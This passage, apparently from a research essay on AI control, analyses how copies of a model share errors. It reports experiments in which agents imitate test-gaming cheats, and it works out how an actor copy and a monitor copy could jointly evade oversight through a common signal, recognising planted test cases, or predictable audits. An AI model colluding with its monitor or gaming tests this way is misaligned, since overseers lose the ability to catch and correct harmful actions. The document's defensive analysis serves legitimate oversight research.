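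Some of the remaining dependence was specific to the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as difficulty and accuracy predicted. The factor was 1.37 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess. Difficulty therefore accounts for a factor of about 11 of Opus's 18.6, and the model's own tendencies account for the remaining factor of 1.66.

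Better accuracy bought surprisingly little protection. The table covers players who had received a hint, which gave the models some evidence about their convention.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| Three copies are all wrong | 16% | 9% |
| Three independent copies would all be wrong | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Equivalent number of independent copies | 1.64 | 1.11 |

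If a copy errs with probability pₜ on player t, the probability that n copies with private draws all err is the average of pₜⁿ over players. A stronger model gets more of the doubtful cases right, but it may keep a few blind spots where pₜ is close to 1. When one sample from Opus misread a player who had received a hint, the other three did so too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. At maximum thinking effort, Opus wrote 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate about these players.

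Teams of four different Claude models did slightly better. Three of the models were all wrong about a hinted player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs of agents that had to meet set requirements. Their failures were strongly associated even when neither agent saw the other's output. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association but did not eliminate it.

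Shared errors can hurt or help, depending on the task. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that if two copies each err 20% of the time, both err in 4% of cases when their errors are independent and in 20% when they share every error. Sharing errors is therefore worse when the second copy is a backup. But if the task fails whenever either copy errs, it fails in 36% of cases with independent errors and only 20% with shared ones. These error rates are far above 1%, and the study doesn't show how strongly copies' rare, deliberate actions are correlated.

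### Copies that imitate each other

Copies can also become dependent over time by watching each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The agents' instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure.

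When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated while the record was still empty, so imitation couldn't explain their cheating. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. The sentence was a common cause because every copy read it, but without this test its effect would have looked like an effect of teamwork.

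To isolate imitation, Vaid planted a cheat in some agents' records and kept the rest of the setup the same. One accepted cheat more than doubled Luna's cheating rate, to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's more than tripled, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection, since 34% of the Luna agents who saw one in the record still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them.

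Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The planted-record experiments are better evidence of influence, because neighbours in a network also shared a problem, and the rate of cheating depended on the problem. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

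Imitation can make a rare action more dangerous when copies draw privately than when they share a signal. Suppose 16 copies each have an independent 1% chance of cheating in the first round. At least one cheats 15% of the time. If the check accepts the cheat and the others copy it as readily as Vaid's teams did, nearly the whole team will soon be cheating. If the copies instead acted on a shared signal with a 1% chance of triggering cheating, this would happen only 1% of the time. With private draws and no shared record, it would almost never happen.

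Imitation, unlike a common signal, starts with a small incident that someone can catch, and the timing of the response matters. With a warning from an honest agent in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat in the record carried no label, and 82% did when the check had already accepted it.

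## When one copy monitors another

When a developer has one copy of a model check another copy's work, the value of the check depends on how often both copies fail on the same task. To work out how badly the arrangement could fail, a human overseer can treat the acting copy (the actor) and the monitoring copy (the monitor) as a team playing against the overseer, even if they have no common aim. The team scores whenever the actor defects, meaning it does something harmful that its instructions forbid, and the monitor doesn't report it. This counts the same whether the monitor stays silent on purpose or misses the defection by mistake.

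### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose the actor defects on 1% of 10,000 tasks, and on 1% of tasks the monitor would fail to report a defection if there were one. Let r be the correlation between the actor's defections and the monitor's failures to report. The expected number of defections is 100 for any r. By the formula for joint probability, the expected number of unreported defections is 1 + 99r, and the expected number of reported defections is 99(1 − r).

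| How the choices are related | Unreported defections | Reported defections | Misses in 1,000 planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 11 | 89 | 10 |
| Fully common signal | 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the choices are independent, the overseer gets its first report after about 101 tasks on average and can then stop the actor. With a correlation of 0.1, the first report comes after about 112 tasks, so a weak correlation can't conceal an actor that keeps defecting. The correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to keep the expected number of reports in 10,000 tasks below one.

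A weak correlation matters much more if a single unreported defection could do lasting damage. The chance that the actor's first defection goes unreported is 1% with independent choices, about 11% with a correlation of 0.1, and 100% with a common signal. Adding a second monitoring copy would cut unreported defections from one in 10,000 tasks to one in a million if all three copies chose independently, but would not reduce them if all three followed the common signal.

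### What planted cases measure

The last column of the table refers to a standard test of a monitor, in which the overseer plants known defections among the ordinary cases and counts how many the monitor reports. Airport security agencies run this kind of test when they try to smuggle weapons past their own inspectors, as do retailers when they hire mystery shoppers. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) uses these examples to introduce a theory of how to motivate a monitor whose diligence nobody else can see.

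In Rahman's model, an owner occasionally and secretly asks a worker to slack off, and pays the monitor only for reports that match what the worker was told to do. Suppose checking costs the monitor $1 of effort and the owner asks for slacking 1% of the time. The owner pays about $1.01 for a correct report of work and $100 for a correct report of slacking. A monitor who checks earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting the effort. A monitor who reports without checking also earns $1 on average, so is no better off.

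Rahman points out that the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which instruction he received. The monitor can then give the right answer without looking. Copies with a common signal don't need to communicate, because the monitor already knows from the signal when the actor will really defect.

The overseer can't detect this with planted cases. The overseer plants them without regard to the signal, so only about 1% coincide with the monitor's silences. They measure the monitor's marginal miss rate, which is the chance that it misses a defection on an average task. The overseer needs to know how likely the monitor is to miss a defection on the tasks where the actor really defects, which is 1%, 11% or 100% in the three rows of the table. Ten misses in 1,000 planted cases may also look like honest error, since any monitor overlooks some subtle cases.

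The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor that looked for cheating by AI models. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how often it missed cheating. Because the monitor could still miss some instances, AISI treated its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds.

A monitor that always stays silent needs no signal. It lets all 100 defections through, as a perfectly coordinated monitor does, but it also fails every planted case, so a few tests are enough to catch it. With private draws, a monitor that stays silent more often lets more defections through but is also more likely to fail a planted case. If it stays silent on half of all tasks, about 50 of the 100 defections go unreported, but its chance of passing ten planted cases is less than one in 1,000.

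Planted cases also limit the harm from a common signal. A defection goes unreported only if the monitor is silent, so unreported defections can't be more frequent than silences. If the monitor misses 0.1% of planted cases, at most about 10 defections in 10,000 tasks can go unreported, even with a perfect signal. An overseer would need about 3,000 planted cases without a miss to establish with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%.

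This limit holds only if the monitor treats planted defections like real ones. Suppose it recognises 90% of the planted cases and reports all of those, but fails to report 10% of all other defections, planted or real. Its measured miss rate is still 1%, but its miss rate on real defections is 10%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance for all six models it examined. A model can carry that information without acting on it, but given this result, an overseer can't assume the tests are disguised. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some awareness of testing may be unavoidable. Nobody yet uses these models in many of the dangerous situations that evaluators simulate, so a well-informed model has reason to suspect a test.

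Planted cases can also make a monitor look better than it is, even when it isn't hiding anything. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how correct or risky actions were. The models were more lenient when they had just taken the action in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. For code, a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the rating was a follow-up question, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented malicious instructions hidden in the code.

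The bias was weak or absent when someone else had written the action, as is usually true of a planted case. Telling a model that it had written the action didn't produce the bias by itself. The findings of Khullar and colleagues are a reason to prefer a separate monitoring copy, with its own context, to a copy that reviews its own work. But a separate context doesn't remove the dependence that comes from a common signal or shared blind spots.

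### A game with m slots

Inspection games are a standard model of an inspector who can't check everything and an inspectee who gains from breaking a rule unseen. Von Stengel explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) that neither side can safely follow a fixed plan. The inspector would rather save an inspection if the inspectee is going to obey, and the inspectee would rather obey if an inspection is coming, so each wants to be unpredictable.

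Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over m periods, and the inspectee can break the rule once. If the inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and nothing from a detected one, its expected gain is (m − 1)/m by von Stengel's general formula. The inspector does best by being equally likely to inspect in each period.

Suppose the inspectee is now two copies that must act together. There are m slots, each copy chooses one, and the overseer inspects one. The copies succeed only if they choose the same slot and the overseer inspects a different one. As in the monitoring problem, one copy's act helps the team only if the other copy's act coincides with it.

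With a common signal, both copies can choose the same slot uniformly at random. The overseer then inspects that slot with probability 1/m, whatever its strategy, so the copies succeed with probability (m − 1)/m, as the single inspectee did. They can't guarantee more, because an overseer who inspects a random slot finds any matching pair with probability 1/m.

With private draws, the two copies can guarantee at most 1/4, no matter how many slots there are. To prove this, let copy 1 choose slot i with probability xᵢ and copy 2 choose it with probability yᵢ. They both choose slot i with probability xᵢyᵢ. Let sᵢ = √(xᵢyᵢ).

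1. The square root of a product never exceeds the average of the two numbers, so sᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + yᵢ)/2. The xᵢ add up to 1, and so do the yᵢ. Adding over all slots therefore gives a total of at most 1 for the sᵢ.
2. Let slot k be the one with the largest value, sₖ. An overseer who knows the copies' probabilities inspects that slot. The copies then succeed with a probability equal to the sum of sᵢ² over all the other slots.
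3. None of the other values exceeds sₖ, so each sᵢ² is at most sₖ × sᵢ. The other values add up to at most 1 − sₖ, so the probability of success is at most sₖ(1 − sₖ).
4. The product of a number and one minus that number is never more than 1/4, which completes the proof.

Copies reach 1/4 only if both divide their choices evenly between the same two slots, so they still need something shared that leads them to favour the same pair. If each copy instead spreads its choices evenly over all m slots, they succeed with probability (m − 1)/m².

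| Number of slots | Common signal | Private draws, upper limit | Private draws spread over all slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 25% | 1% |

The common signal raises the team's expected payoff by less than a factor of 4 here, although the price of uncorrelation that Basilico and colleagues derived could be as high as m for two team members and one opponent.

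Extra inspections hurt copies with private draws far more than copies with a common signal. If the overseer inspects c slots, it removes the c most likely matches, so by the same proof, copies with private draws succeed with probability at most 1/(4c). With 100 slots and ten inspections, that limit is 2.5%, while copies with a common signal still succeed 90% of the time.

The limit assumes that the overseer knows the copies' probabilities. Suppose two copies always choose slot 7, with no signal and no randomness. An overseer who inspects at random catches them only once in m attempts, the same rate as if they had a perfect common signal. Once the overseer learns that they always choose slot 7, it catches them every time.

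### The overseer's options

Ezaki and colleagues recommend that an overseer generate random numbers in trusted code, meaning ordinary software that the model can't influence, and give each copy a fresh draw for each decision. The models in their experiments followed the supplied draws closely, but none had a reason to ignore them, and the researchers didn't test hostile models. They also suggest, but didn't test, having the software choose which tasks to audit, so that the choice doesn't depend on a model following the draw.

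The overseer can also remove inputs that could act as a common signal. In the slot game, the overseer would scramble the slot names separately for each copy. The real slots the copies chose would then be independent and uniformly random, whatever signal they shared. With ten slots, their chance of success would drop from 90% to 9%.

Lim (1997), in *A rendezvous-evasion game on discrete locations with joint randomization*, studied a more dynamic version in which two agents try to meet at one of n locations before a searcher finds either of them. The agents can randomize jointly, but they have no common names for the locations. Lim proved that they do strictly better if they also agree on a direction around a circle of all the locations. Even then, with ten locations, the searcher wins about 57% of the time. A common random draw therefore helps agents less when they lack a common way to describe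 their choices.

Real tasks are harder to scramble than slots. A monitor has to read the task and the actor's work to judge them, so the two copies always share some input. Engineers also add shared random values on purpose. Ezaki and colleagues mention software tracing, where one shared number makes every component of a system record the same requests, because a record with missing pieces is of little use. They also point out that if a model uses such an input field to decide when to act, an overseer who controls the field can make the model's actions more predictable.

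The monitor could instead be a different model, but the evidence suggests that it would still share many of the actor's habits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared AI judges that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the frontier models in the study, the errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for judges from one company (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

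If the actor's defections and the monitor's silences were correlated to the same degree, 43 of the 100 defections in the example would go unreported with a frontier monitor from another company, and 8 with a small open-weight one. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because errors in judging responses may not predict defections well. The small models were also right only 66% of the time. A weaker monitor that misses 10% of defections by mistake, independently of the actor, would leave 10 unreported, only one fewer than the 11 left by a copy of the actor with a correlation of 0.1.

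Models' mistakes may be becoming more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model judging other models' answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

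Using several different monitors helps less than their pairwise correlations suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. An overseer with five monitors therefore has to measure how often all five miss the same defection.

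The overseer could instead add another monitor to check the first. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses chains in which each monitor investigates the one before it. The monitors care only about their own payoffs, and any two neighbours can make a secret deal. A monitor who discovers a neighbour's false accusation can demand a bribe as large as the neighbour's punishment to stay silent, so an honest report must earn at least that much. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to invent accusations. Since the next monitor doesn't catch every lie, the punishment for lying has to be larger than the reward, which in turn raises the reward the next monitor needs. Strulovici proves that truthful monitoring is impossible in such a chain if the rewards have any upper limit. Copies that share a goal wouldn't need a bribe to cover for each other. The chain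 works only if it includes a monitor who is honest for other reasons.

The remaining option is an audit, in which a trusted person or system examines a random sample of the actor's real work, regardless of what the monitor reported. Audits measure unreported defections directly and work best when the monitor is least reliable.

| How the choices are related | Chance that 100 random audits find an unreported defection | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
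|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 30,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 10% | 2,750 |
| Fully common signal | 63% | 300 |

These figures assume that an audit always recognises a defection. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes imperfect inspections by two probabilities, the chance of a false alarm when the inspectee has obeyed and the chance of no alarm when it hasn't. If auditors overlook a fifth of the defections they examine, the 63% falls to 55%. Auditors could miss a larger share of subtle defections, and an act that looks harmless to both the monitor and the auditor is never counted.

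Audits must also be unpredictable. In the games that von Stengel studies, the inspectee can count the inspections, so it can break the rule safely once the inspector has used them all. If an overseer makes a separate random draw for each task, past audits don't help the actor predict the next one. The audit rate doesn't have to be secret. When the game isn't zero-sum, an inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the inspectee then obeys for as long as inspections remain. This deterrence works only on an actor that takes the chance of detection into account, but random audits can still find the defections of an actor that doesn't.

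### Independent draws and common habits

Ordinary sampling may already provide much of the protection. Copies normally sample their tokens separately, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that one model's separate attempts at the same competition math problem had a pairwise correlation close to zero at temperature 1. Giving the attempts different prompts lowered the score, because there was no correlation left to remove. If a monitor's failures to report were as independent of the actor's defections as those attempts were of each other, only about one task in 10,000 would involve an unreported defection.

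The objection is that this correlation compares attempts at a single problem. Copies' errors can still be strongly correlated across different problems, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found, and an overseer cares about the total over all tasks. Suppose a policy always defects on a particular 100 of 10,000 tasks when it is the actor, and always overlooks defections on those tasks when it is the monitor. All 100 defections then go unreported even if every draw is private, just as they would with a common signal.

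The objection is stronger on this point, but independent draws are still useful because they rule out coordination through the sampler. The overseer can still study the habits that remain. One way is to repeatedly run the tasks that auditors have flagged and test the monitor on the actor's real defections. If the monitor misses far more of these than of ordinary planted cases, its failures to flag them depend on something in the task or in the actor's work.

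The calculation with private draws also assumes that a copy can do something 1% of the time. Language models have so far mostly been poor at taking an action at a low requested rate without an outside source of randomness, though at least one came close. A policy that can't vary its own choices is more likely to fail by always defecting on some tasks and never on others, so the overseer needs audits and planted cases that cover the whole range of tasks the copies will meet.
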